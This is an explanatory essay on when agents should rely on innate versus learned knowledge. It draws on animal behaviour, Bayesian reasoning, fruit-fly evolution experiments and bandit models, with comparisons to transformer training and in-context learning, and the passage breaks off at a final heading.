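# How innate and learned knowledge trade off for agents in changing environments

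## Innate knowledge, learned knowledge and the timescales on which each changes

Innate knowledge is whatever fits an agent to its environment before it has any experience. Learned knowledge is whatever does so as a result of experience, including experience of what others do. Biologists and psychologists have argued over the boundary since Darwin. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they decide how much to build into a system and how much to let it learn in use.

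A newly hatched chick has both innate and learned knowledge. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, review experiments on chicks with no visual experience of faces or moving animals. These chicks prefer to approach patterns laid out like a face, with two spots above and one below. They also prefer points of light that move like a walking animal to the same points rotating as a rigid figure. But chicks don't hatch knowing what their own mother looks like. Through filial imprinting, a chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it comes across, which in nature is usually the hen, and follows it around. This makes sense because faces have looked much the same to every generation of chicks, so a preference for them can be inherited, while the hen differs from brood to brood, so each chick has to learn which one to follow.

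Which knowledge an agent should start with and which it should learn depends on the measure of success. For an animal, that measure is fitness, which biologists often define as the long-term growth rate of a lineage. For an artificial agent, it is the score on the objective its designer chose.

### What counts as innate

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and can do better or worse as a result. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, point out that two fields separate the agent from its environment differently. Behavioural ecologists treat the whole organism as the agent and everything outside it as the environment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards, the agent is only the part that runs the learning algorithm, so an animal's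 hunger would count as part of the environment.

Scientists have never agreed on a definition of "innate", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded the study of animal behaviour known as ethology, relied heavily on a test called the deprivation experiment, in which researchers raise an animal with no chance to learn a behaviour and see whether the behaviour appears anyway. In *Captive Rearing Experiments Confirm Song Development without Learning*, Touchton, Seddon and Tobias (2014) reared spotted antbird chicks in soundproofed aviaries, some in silence and some with recordings of another species, and concluded that the antbirds develop their song without learning it. Bellbirds, by contrast, sing abnormally if they grow up in isolation, according to *Cross-species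 parallels in babbling*.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that withholding an experience from an animal shows only that the behavior can develop without that experience. An antbird in a silent aviary can still hear itself. Ruling that out requires deafening the bird, and when researchers deafened young eastern phoebes, the birds still went on to sing normally. Even a deafened bird has other kinds of experience, and Tinbergen came to agree with Lehrman about what such experiments can prove.

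Lorenz replied in 1965 by asking where the information behind a behaviour came from, instead of whether the behaviour is innate. A person gets calluses on her palms where rubbing produces them. Ostriches hatch with calluses that already match the pressure points on their legs, so the match must come from the history of the species. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (Shea, 2012) gives a similar case. Male and female purple-throated carib hummingbirds grow differently shaped bills, each matching a different flower, but flowers play no part in shaping the bill as it grows. Natural selection produced the match by favouring birds whose bills happened to fit.

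Shea would drop the word "innate", at least for human psychology, because people use it to infer that an adaptation must be unlearned, and therefore fixed and universal. In humans those inferences often fail. He also adds culture, a source of information missing from Lorenz's scheme, through which individuals gain knowledge they could not have worked out in one lifetime. His objection is a good one against combining these meanings in one word, but we can still ask Lorenz's question about where knowledge comes from, and the answer is enough to separate innate from learned knowledge, even in some awkward cases. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species at hatching, but this preference is learned, because it comes partly from hearing their own calls inside the egg. The antbirds' adult song is innate, although they took at least 79 days to produce it.

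### Why innate does not mean fixed

Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype, or of one trained network, to respond differently depending on its experience. Plasticity can itself be innate. The water flea *Daphnia* grows defensive armour only if it detects chemical traces of predators while it develops. Frankenhuis and colleagues note that the flea finds out whether predators are about, but does not learn what to do about them. It inherits the whole rule "if predators, then armour". Sticklebacks inherit less of their response to food. They try out different ways of handling it and keep the ones that work best.

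Animals can also inherit a bias about what to learn. Rats readily connect a taste with later sickness, and a sight or sound with an electric shock, but have more trouble with the opposite pairings. In other cases, animals inherit a way of organizing what they learn. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, cites place cells, neurons that tend to fire when an animal is in one particular spot. The tendency to form these cells is innate, but the animal learns the map they make up of each environment.

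Trial-and-error learning also depends on an inherited way to evaluate outcomes. An animal cannot wait to see how many descendants it leaves before judging whether an action worked. Reward systems in the brain instead reinforce behaviour that tended to serve its ancestors well. A bird may learn where to feed entirely from experience, for example, but inherit its liking for sugar. Frankenhuis and colleagues describe computer experiments that searched for the reward system that best helped an agent reproduce. The best choice depended closely on the agent's limitations and the range of environments it was likely to meet, so there seems to be no universally good set of rewards to inherit.

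### The timescales of change

Artificial agents also change on several timescales. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, consists of units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight or parameter. Training adjusts these parameters over a very large dataset, and storing knowledge in them this way is called in-weights learning. In-context learning means adapting to information in the prompt, the text the model receives in use, without changing any parameters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes in-context learning as a shift from slow and often compute-intensive parameter updates to a fast computation inside the network.

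| Agent | Process | What changes | Typical time | When, for the agent that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | Evolution | How common each gene is in a population | Many generations | Before its experience begins |
| Organism | Culture | Skills and beliefs that individuals pass on | Days to many generations | During its life |
| Organism | Individual learning | One animal's nervous system | Seconds to a lifetime | During its life |
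| Artificial | Design | Architecture, objective, learning algorithm | Months to years | Before training |
| Artificial | Training | All parameters, usually from random values | Up to months | Before deployment |
| Artificial | Fine-tuning | Some or all parameters, on a smaller dataset | Hours to weeks | Usually before deployment |
| Artificial | Prompt | The network's internal activity only | Seconds to hours | During use |

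The table's rows overlap somewhat. Culture, for example, outlasts individuals, but each individual has to learn it. Engineers can also build networks that span several rows. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Nested Learning, a Google method in which some parts of a network update quickly to handle the immediate context, slower parts capture more stable patterns, and the deep layers stay mostly fixed.

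### Where the comparison between evolution and training breaks

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, draw a useful but limited parallel between the two halves of the table, in which weights correspond to a genotype and the prompt to an environmental cue. A *Daphnia* with fixed genes grows armour or not depending on the chemicals in the water, just as a transformer with fixed weights gives different answers depending on its prompt.

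Whether a model's knowledge counts as learned or innate depends on whether we consider the training run or the deployed model. For the developer, pre-training (the first and largest round of training, usually on text) is learning, because the network starts out useless and improves with data. But the copy of the model that answers a user's question had all that knowledge before its first conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. So a fact about Paris stored in the weights is learned for the training run and innate for the deployed model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that pre-training has no exact biological counterpart. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning,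 and that in-context learning falls somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning. His reason is that models begin with random weights and need trillions of words, while a human brain begins with much of its structure in place.

Evolution and pre-training also pass on different things. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Karpathy calls pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point that has a lot built in. His example of what evolution itself can build in is the newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. Patel objects that a trained model's weights amount to a finished brain, whereas DNA is far too small to list a brain's connections. On that view, evolution mainly supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, and pre-training supplies the knowledge. Karpathy largely agrees about DNA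 but replies that pre-training does both, filling the network with facts and building the circuits that make in-context learning possible. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the circuits.

Training and evolution also differ in the quality of their feedback. Gradient descent works out for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. In a network with a billion parameters, one step uses a billion such slopes. An animal's life gives natural selection roughly one number, its count of surviving offspring, with no indication of which genes were responsible. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a handful of assumptions, evolution also follows the gradient of fitness on average and in the limit, but he grants that calculating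 the gradient directly is vastly more efficient.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that each generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning and then dies, losing everything it learned except what culture passes on. Nothing equivalent happens within a training run, where each update starts from the parameters that the last one left. Pope concludes that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. That seems right for predictions about the speed of progress, which depend on these details, but too strong for the narrower question of when built-in knowledge beats learning, because both kinds of agent face that choice.

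### Priors and evidence

Bayes' rule gives a common language for that choice. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to possible states of the world before it observes anything. If H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The left side is the probability of H after seeing E, and P(H) is the prior. The arithmetic is easier in odds, where the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The rule gives the best answer available, and an animal's inherited wiring can approximate it without the animal doing the calculation. *How to grow a self*, which treats the brain as an approximate Bayesian machine, counts newborns' ability to detect faces as an internal model that comes from the genes.

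Suppose a bird must judge whether a feeding site is rich or poor. At a rich site it finds food on 80% of visits, at a poor site on 20%, and each visit is independent of the last. An empty visit is then four times as likely at a poor site (80% against 20%), so each one divides the odds of "rich" by four. Compare a bird that starts undecided with one that inherits 99% confidence that such sites are rich:

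| Empty visits in a row | Undecided bird: chance the site is rich | Confident bird: chance the site is rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 20% | 96% |
| 2 | 6% | 86% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 28% |

The confident bird needs four failures before it thinks the site is more likely poor than rich. Those trips are wasted if the site is poor, but if it is rich, the prior protects the bird from being misled by bad luck. One visit in five to a rich site fails, and a single failure is enough to mislead the bird's undecided neighbour.

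How long a bird holds on to its prior also depends on how informative each visit is. If the success rates were 60% and 40%, each empty visit would divide the odds by only 1.5, and a bird that starts at 99% would need twelve in a row to change its mind. Raising the prior has a smaller effect. With the original rates, a bird that starts at 99.99% changes its mind after seven empty visits, just three more than the bird at 99%. Only a prior of exactly 100% stays the same whatever the bird observes, and this is how a Bayesian model represents a fixed response.

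### Outer and inner loops

An agent can get a good prior from experience of many similar problems. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a slow optimisation over many tasks that produces a fast way of adapting to one task. Researchers call the slow process the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop. In an artificial system, the inner loop is roughly the period in which the agent adapts to a given task. The outer loop scores how well the agent did, adjusts its starting parameters or its learning rule so that the next round of adaptation goes better, and repeats this with new tasks. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, liken the inner loop to an animal's development and the outer loop to evolution.

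An outer loop can also run within one lifetime. Wang describes a classic experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, only one of which brought a reward, regardless of its position. A new pair appeared every six trials. The best policy is to guess on the first trial, then stay with that object if it brought the reward and switch if it did not. The monkeys learned this policy only after long practice with many pairs, and by then they needed just one trial to identify the rewarded object in a new pair.

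Such training can produce a prior in the strict sense. Wang cites a result that training a network on a family of related tasks is equivalent to learning the prior that minimises error on new tasks from the same family. In some methods, the prior is stored in the network's starting parameters, which a few further updates adapt to the task. In others, the parameters stay fixed during a task and the network's changing activity tracks the evidence, much as when a language model adapts to its prompt.

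The phrase "from the same family" matters because the rule the monkeys learned can fail on other kinds of problems. If the experimenters had moved the reward to the other object on every trial, the rule would have picked the wrong object on every trial after the first, which is worse than choosing at random.

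## How the predictability of the environment decides between a fixed response and a learned one

Environmental change selects both for and against learning. If the right response never changes, an animal can inherit it, and an animal that has to discover it loses time and makes mistakes. If the right response changes very quickly, whatever an animal learns goes out of date before the animal can use it. Selection should therefore favor learning only between these extremes. Biologists have long explained learning as an adaptation to change, yet knowing that an environment changes is not enough to predict whether the animals in it will evolve to learn. Dunlap and Stephens (2016) discuss this paradox in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*.

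### Change between generations and change within a lifetime

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens resolved much of the paradox in 1991 by separating two kinds of predictability. One is how well the conditions in one generation predict those in the next. The other is how well conditions early in an animal's life predict those later in the same life. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion, which is that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation. The two kinds of predictability give four combinations:

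| | Early life predicts later life | Early life does not predict later life |
|---|---|---|
| **Parents' conditions predict offspring's** | A fixed response works, so learning adds little | A fixed response that suits average conditions works best |
| **Parents' conditions do not predict offspring's** | Learning pays | Neither genes nor experience help much |

In the left-hand column, a newly hatched chick's innate preference for faces is an example of the upper cell, and its imprinting is an example of the lower one, since the hen it imprints on stays the same while the chick grows up.

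A single rate of change can affect both kinds of predictability. Suppose that one of two foods is safe each season, and that the safe food switches before the next season with probability c. One animal inherits the choice that was right for its parent ten seasons earlier. Another observes which food is safe and acts on that a season later. The learner is right with probability 1 − c. The inheritor is right if the safe food has switched an even number of times over the ten seasons, which has probability (1 + (1 − 2c)¹⁰)/2.

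| Chance of a switch each season | Inherited choice is right | Learned choice is right | Advantage of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | none |
| 1% | 91% | 99% | 8 points |
| 10% | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
| 30% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |

As change speeds up from zero, the inherited choice loses accuracy first, because the safe food has ten seasons in which to switch, compared with one for the learned choice. By the time the chance of a switch reaches 30%, the inherited choice is no better than a coin toss, so further change harms only the learner. These figures overstate how well inheritance keeps up with change, since natural selection usually needs many generations to replace one response with another.

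The table stops at 50% because beyond that point the environment becomes more predictable again. If the safe food switched in 90% of seasons, an animal could be right 90% of the time by choosing the opposite of what it last saw. Some foraging birds have a bias of this sort. Among the known predispositions in learning, Versace and Vallortigara list a preference for "win-shift" over "win-stay", meaning that the bird leaves a place after finding food there. That makes sense for a bird that has just emptied a flower of its nectar.

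Learning requires a dependable relation between past and present, usually measured by autocorrelation, the correlation between conditions at one time and conditions a step later. In *A reaction norm framework for the evolution of learning*, Wright, Haaland and colleagues simulated the evolution of plasticity with and without learning, and varied how much error individuals made in judging their surroundings. They describe learning as an adaptation that promotes plasticity in autocorrelated environments, where earlier experience usefully informs current expectations. Many other models address the same question, but they are hard to compare. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) found that the meaning of "change" varies markedly between models, and argued for standard measures.

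### How reliable experience has to be

*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) divides environmental change into two quantities that an experimenter can set separately. Suppose an animal has to choose between two actions, A and B. The certainty, p, is the probability that A is the better action in a given generation. The reliability, r, is the probability that the animal's experience correctly indicates the better action.

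Give an animal one point for choosing the best action and nothing for choosing the other, and assume for now that learning is free. An animal that always does A scores p on average. An animal that always does B scores 1 − p. An animal that follows its experience is right with probability r in the generations when A is best and also with probability r when B is best, so it scores p × r + (1 − p) × r, which is just r. Learning therefore wins when

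r > max(p, 1 − p),

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. Experience has to be right more often than the better of the two fixed responses.

Suppose a fly can lay its eggs on either of two fruits. In one environment, orange is the better fruit in 90% of generations, and a fly's experience identifies the better fruit 80% of the time, so an innate preference for orange does better than learning. In another environment, experience is right only 60% of the time, but learning does better because orange is the better fruit in just 55% of generations.

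Bayes' rule leads to the same threshold. When a fly's experience indicates B, the odds that B really is the best action are (1 − p)/p × r/(1 − r). They exceed 1 exactly when r is greater than p. In the first environment the odds are (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2), or 0.44, so orange still has a 69% probability of being the better fruit. The fly should lay on orange whatever it has experienced, so its experience is of no use. In the second environment the odds are 1.23, and the fly should switch.

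On a graph of r against p, the lines r = p and r = 1 − p divide the square into four triangles, a little like a flag, and Dunlap and colleagues call this the flag model. Learning works best in the top triangle, and fixed responses work best in the two side triangles. In the bottom triangle, experience is wrong so often that the best policy is to do the opposite of what it indicates, as with the food that switches in 90% of seasons.

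The paradox is less strange when we separate two kinds of change. Change from one generation to the next pulls p towards 50%, which makes learning easier to justify. Learning is harder to justify when the environment changes within a lifetime, between the moment an animal learns something and the moment it acts on it, because this lowers r. If learning itself lowers an animal's fitness, r must exceed the threshold by enough to offset the loss.

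The rule depends on how payoffs combine over time. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so biologists judge strategies in varying environments by their geometric mean fitness. In the environment with p at 90% and r at 80%, assume that a right choice leaves two surviving offspring per parent and a wrong one leaves only 0.1. Over ten typical generations, a lineage with the fixed preference doubles nine times and shrinks to a tenth once, so it grows about 51-fold. If learners make their mistakes independently, 80% of them are right in every generation, and their lineage grows about 124-fold. The learners win although r is lower than p, because only some of them fail in any generation. But if the same misleading experience reaches every learner at once, their lineage doubles in eight generations and shrinks to a tenth in two, so it grows less than threefold. The simple rule holds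 exactly in this case, which is also the relevant one for a laboratory cage where every fly gets the same training.

### Fruit flies that evolved to learn faster

Breeders have known for decades that breeding from the best learners can produce rats or flies that learn better. This artificial selection shows that learning ability is heritable, but it favors learning even when it harms the animal. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes an experiment, run with Tadeusz Kawecki, in which learning helped only if it led a fly to lay more eggs in the right place. In this approach, called experimental evolution, researchers set up an environment and let selection act on whatever traits help in it.

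The flies descended from 2,000 that the researchers had caught in Basel. Every generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one dish also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then replaced both dishes with fresh, quinine-free ones, and did so again three hours later. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter at the start. The bitter fruit was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones. All larvae grew up on ordinary cornmeal, so they couldn't pick up a taste for either fruit before adulthood.

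Eight populations lived under this regime, and eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine. A fixed preference for orange was right in half the generations, so the rule's p was 50% for all the flies. For the selected flies, quinine always marked the fruit to avoid, so r was 100%. The control flies had no cue, so they could not learn from experience which fruit's eggs would survive.

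At the start, flies showed no sign of avoiding the fruit that had been bitter a few hours earlier. The selected populations consistently laid a larger share of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls did, from generation 15 in the middle three hours and from generation 17 in the last three. Mery calculates that by generation 23 their learning would have given them a 15% advantage in geometric mean fitness. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 generations. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 wiped out one selected and one control population, and progress was slower afterwards, probably because the survivors had lost genetic variation.

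The selected flies had not evolved a new preference. Without training, they divided their eggs between the fruits in much the same way as the controls. What had changed was how they responded to training:

| Test | Selected flies | Control flies |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with bitter fruit needed for a clear response | 45 minutes | 135 to 225 minutes |
| Response after 315 minutes | Same as controls | Same as selected flies |
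| Response 3 hours after training ended | Still clear | Undetectable, already by 2 hours |
| Response when trained on apple and tomato instead | Clear | None |

Both groups reached the same maximum response, and from the first generation, flies laid only about 2% of their eggs on the quinine dish, so the selected flies probably weren't just more sensitive to bitterness. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reports that the selected flies were also better at learning to avoid a smell paired with violent shaking. Taste is an even less likely explanation for this result, because the task involved no fruit, quinine or egg-laying. Selection on one narrow problem had improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant events, but that ability also reduced the flies' fitness in some ways.

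The experiment shows that learning evolves where the rule predicts its greatest advantage. It can't locate the boundary between learning and a fixed response, because the researchers kept p at 50% throughout and compared perfect experience with none. It also started with animals that could already learn a little, as the controls showed when they were trained for longer. In the simulations of *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, learning persisted across a broad range of environmental conditions, but only after the modellers fixed the number of learning episodes at 20 for the first 10,000 generations and then let it evolve. Each simulation began with randomly connected networks that gained nothing from learning, so without this period the time spent learning could shrink to zero before the networks improved enough to use it. The certainty and reliability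 rule compares a working learner with a fixed response, so it doesn't predict whether a working learner will evolve in the first place.

### Varying certainty and reliability separately

In their 2009 experiment, Dunlap and Stephens again used fruit flies, but varied the certainty of the best action and the reliability of experience independently over 30 generations. This separated two explanations that Mery and Kawecki's design could not. If variation between generations were enough to produce learning, then learning should have evolved wherever the best action was uncertain. If reliable experience were enough, it should have evolved wherever experience was reliable.

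Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports, in the doctoral thesis that contains the experiment, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, that whether learning evolved depended on an interaction between the certainty of the best action and the reliability of experience. The effect of each variable depends on the level of the other, as implied by the threshold r > max(p, 1 − p), under which learning is worthwhile only if experience is more reliable than the best action is certain. Raising the reliability of experience from 60% to 80% makes learning worthwhile if the best action is 70% certain. It makes no difference at 90% certainty, where learning still isn't worthwhile, or at 55%, where it already was.

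This is the most direct evidence for the rule, though there is little other direct evidence. In 2019, Dunlap and colleagues described the literature that directly tests the evolution of learning as still small. The pandemic then closed Dunlap's laboratory, which lost the evolved populations it had kept for follow-up work, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*. The laboratory is planning new experiments. Ku, Griffiths and Chan have tested the same two variables in transformers.

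In Mery's later work, learning improved even in flies that he selected in a constant environment. The rule does not predict this, because a fixed preference should have been enough there.

### Why some lessons are easier than others

Reliability can also differ between the things an animal might learn about. *Sinking In*, by Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, describes the best-known evidence for the bias in what rats learn, a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. The rats experienced a flavour together with lights and sounds, and then either became ill or were given an electric shock to the feet. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour, and those that had been shocked avoided the lights and sounds. All the rats had experienced the same combination of cues, so what they learned seemed to depend on whether a cue and its consequence belonged together.

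Psychologists call this prepared learning. At the time, many of them believed that one general process handled all associations, and the result was hard to fit into that view. The evolutionary explanation is that spoiled or poisonous food has a taste and has made rats sick throughout their evolution, whereas lights and noises are poor predictors of what will make a rat sick. This is plausible, but nobody could measure how reliable those cues had been for the ancestors of laboratory rats. Dunlap told UMSL, her university, that earlier explanations of prepared learning were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking".

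With flies, an experimenter can control what earlier generations experience. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, built a model in which the key variable is how reliably a stimulus, an action and its consequence are associated. They tested it by letting flies choose where to lay eggs on surfaces that had both a colour and an odour. Quinine again gave the flies something to learn from. In some populations, only colour reliably indicated where eggs would survive, so if a blue surface with a particular odour had contained quinine, the researchers discarded all eggs from blue surfaces, whatever their odour. In others, only odour was reliable, and in the rest, either both cues were reliable or neither was.

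After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue, odour or colour, had been reliable for their population than about the other. To see how much this bias could help, suppose that colour is always right and odour is right half the time. A fly that learns only about colour never makes a mistake. A fly that learns about both cues and gives them equal weight is right whenever they agree, which is half the time, and has to guess when they disagree, so it is right only 75% of the time.

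The selected flies still needed training to find out where to lay their eggs, but they inherited a bias about which part of the training to learn from. A lineage can therefore evolve to depend more on experience while becoming more selective about which parts of it to learn from, and the reliability of that experience determines both changes.

Heyes and colleagues doubt that the bias lies in learning itself. The flies might have evolved to pay more attention to colour or to odour, with no change in how they form associations. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it used only one type of outcome, the taste of quinine. A test that could separate them would vary both the type of cue and the type of outcome. *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014) quotes Stephens on a similar gap. He wanted to know what happens inside the nervous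 systems of flies that learn so differently.

Heyes and colleagues also criticise the rat experiment on the basis of later studies, which found that rats do avoid a flavour paired with shock if the interval between the two is longer, and that they have no difficulty learning that cues other than flavour predict illness. Injections that cause nausea and injections that cause pain put rats off a flavour equally quickly, but a cue that predicts nausea produces expressions of disgust, while a cue that predicts pain makes the rat freeze. This is also true of cues that aren't flavours. Heyes and colleagues conclude that evolution has specialised the responses and left the learning process much as it was, although they grant that these studies don't rule out a specialised learning process. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* takes an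 intermediate position, treating the rats' bias as a case of tuning the same associative mechanism to different conditions.

These objections matter more for understanding how a rat's brain works than for the choice between innate and learned knowledge. If flies evolve to attend to colour after 40 generations in which colour was reliable, then past reliability has determined what they learn from a given experience, whichever part of the nervous system changed. The rats are weaker evidence than textbooks suggest, because the original contrast holds only in part and because nobody controlled the rats' evolutionary history.

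### Predictability and plasticity without learning

Plasticity doesn't require learning, as the water flea's armour shows. Wright and colleagues define ordinary plasticity as a response to the current environment, whereas in learning the response to the same environment also depends on past experience. But an inherited response can also go out of date, particularly if it takes time to carry out, so theory predicts that unpredictable environments select against plasticity too.

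Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, tested this with *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga from salt lakes. A robot changed the salinity of 32 populations twice a week for about a year and a half, or more than 500 generations. All the populations had the same average salinity and the same amount of variation in the long run, but they differed in autocorrelation, with target values of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The square of the autocorrelation is the share of the variation in salinity that the previous value explains, so predictability was 25%, 0%, 25% and 81%. The two groups at 25% went through changes that were equally predictable but different in size, because salinity tended to jump from one side of the average to the other with an autocorrelation of −0.5 and to stay on the same side with 0.5.

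The researchers then moved samples from every population into weak and strong brine, and for ten days measured the size, internal complexity and chlorophyll of individual cells. A bigger difference between the two samples meant a more plastic population. Cells in strong brine became smaller and held less chlorophyll, but populations with a less predictable history changed less. The effect appeared mostly when the cells were multiplying slowly, not during the rapid growth phase, when biologists usually measure microbes.

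An alga can change its volume quickly, but adjusting what is inside the cell takes longer. If the salinity three or four days from now is unrelated to the salinity today, the cell may be adjusted to the wrong conditions by the time it finishes. A learner has the same problem when its knowledge goes out of date. However, the experiment measures plasticity rather than learning. It does not show that a cell's response depended on the outcomes of earlier responses, so it supports the general principle about predictability without testing the rule for learning.

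The results of a recent temperature experiment are more complicated. Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, kept fruit flies for 11 generations at a constant 27 °C, on a regular daily cycle between 21 °C and 33 °C, or on a cycle with the same temperatures in random order. They tested some flies straight from these conditions, and others after two generations at 27 °C so that any remaining differences between populations would be genetic. Flies from the regular cycle had evolved better survival, but this showed only after the two generations at 27 °C. Flies from the random cycle survived less well when tested directly, and laid fewer eggs after the two generations at 27 °C.

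Vinton and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that any variable environment selects for more plasticity. It is not evidence about learning, because they measured survival and egg-laying, which are life-history traits, and set the flies no learning task. Their "random" treatment was also only partly random, since they drew a new order of temperatures every Monday and repeated it each day for the rest of the week. A fly could not have inherited the right expectation for a given hour, but after a day or two it had experienced the whole week's pattern. In Stephens's terms, learning could therefore have some benefit, and an experiment that tested whether such flies come to anticipate the next change in temperature would bear on his model much more directly.

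## How lifetime, difficulty and the cost of learning shift the balance

The certainty and reliability rule takes the accuracy of experience as given. But accuracy usually takes time to acquire, and a learner does badly in the meantime. Whether learning is worth that time depends on how long the learner has left to use what it learns.

Suppose an animal has an innate response that is right 80% of the time. If it learns instead, it is right only 50% of the time for its first n trials, and 95% of the time from then on. Over a lifetime of T trials, the innate response is right 0.8T times on average. The learner is right 0.5n + 0.95(T − n) times, which comes to 0.95T − 0.45n. The learner therefore does better only if 0.15T is greater than 0.45n, or T > 3n. A better innate response quickly raises the lifetime needed:

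| Innate response is right | Learner's advantage once trained | Lifetime needed | If learning takes 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 points | More than 3n | More than 60 trials |
| 90% | 5 points | More than 9n | More than 180 trials |
| 94% | 1 point | More than 45n | More than 900 trials |
| 95% | None | Learning never pays | Learning never pays |

On each trial spent learning, the learner averages 0.45 fewer correct responses than on a later trial, however good the innate response is. The advantage that has to make up for this loss changes down the table.

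Lifetime also affects the relative benefit of learning fast. An animal that learns in 10 trials instead of 20 gains 4.5 correct responses however long it lives. That improves its total by about 5% if it has 100 trials, but only 0.5% if it has 1,000. So although short-lived animals have less reason to learn, those that do learn benefit proportionally more from learning fast.

### When it is best not to learn

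In the example, learning takes a fixed number of trials. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, instead calculated how many trials an agent should devote to learning, allowing for zero. Their agent faces a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which it repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and receives a reward. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other arm's average reward, μ, stays the same throughout a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Individual rewards from this arm vary around μ with standard deviation σl.

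The safe arm is better on average, so an agent with no experience should prefer it. Lifetimes differ more as σp increases, so the uncertain arm is better more often. A larger σl makes the problem harder because an agent needs more pulls to average out the noise.

The agent first tries the uncertain arm n times. It then estimates μ by taking a weighted average of the prior mean, −1, and the mean reward it has received, r̄:

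μ̂ = (−1/σp² + n × r̄/σl²) / (1/σp² + n/σl²).

It spends the rest of its life on whichever arm now seems better. The best number of exploratory pulls, n*, is the n that maximises

−n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)].

The first term is the cost of exploring, since each pull of the uncertain arm loses 1 on average. The second term is what the agent earns afterwards. It has T − n pulls left, and earns μ on each of them if its estimate came out above 0, which has probability P(μ̂ > 0). Otherwise it returns to the safe arm and earns nothing. E stands for the average over all the lifetimes the agent might have. An agent that never explores scores exactly 0, so exploring is worthwhile only if some n makes the total positive. Here are the solutions for four cases:

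| σp | σl | Lifetime (pulls) | Lifetimes in which the uncertain arm is better | Best number of exploratory pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 2% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 37% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 37% | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 37% | About 110 |

In the first case, the uncertain arm is so rarely better that nothing the agent could learn would make up for the reward it expects to lose on even one pull. In the third case, an agent that knew μ from birth would earn about 76 points on average over its 100 pulls, so adapting to the right arm would be very valuable. But the rewards are so noisy that the agent cannot learn μ in time, and its best policy is to always take the safe arm. If it lived ten times as long, it should explore.

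Behaviour is usually expected to be innate when the same response suits nearly every member of a species. Lange and Sprekeler's main conclusion is that behaviour should also be innate when it is too complex to learn in the time available, even where adapting would help a great deal. A clear example would be an animal whose innate response is often wrong and whose life is too short to learn a better one. A newborn zebra that runs after its mother within minutes has no time to practise, but running suits nearly every zebra, so the older explanation covers it too.

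The boundary between learning and not learning is also sharp. With σp at 1 and σl at 3, an agent that lives for 367 pulls should never try the uncertain arm, but one that lives for 368 should try it nine times. Exploring is worthwhile only if it lasts long enough to have a real chance of changing the agent's mind, so one or two tries are never best. After a single pull, the reward would have to be above 9 to outweigh the prior, which happens less than once in 1,000 lifetimes. These thresholds apply to an agent that commits to n pulls in advance. An agent that could stop after a few bad rewards would lose less by exploring, so exploring should become worthwhile at a somewhat shorter lifetime.

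### Networks that learned not to learn

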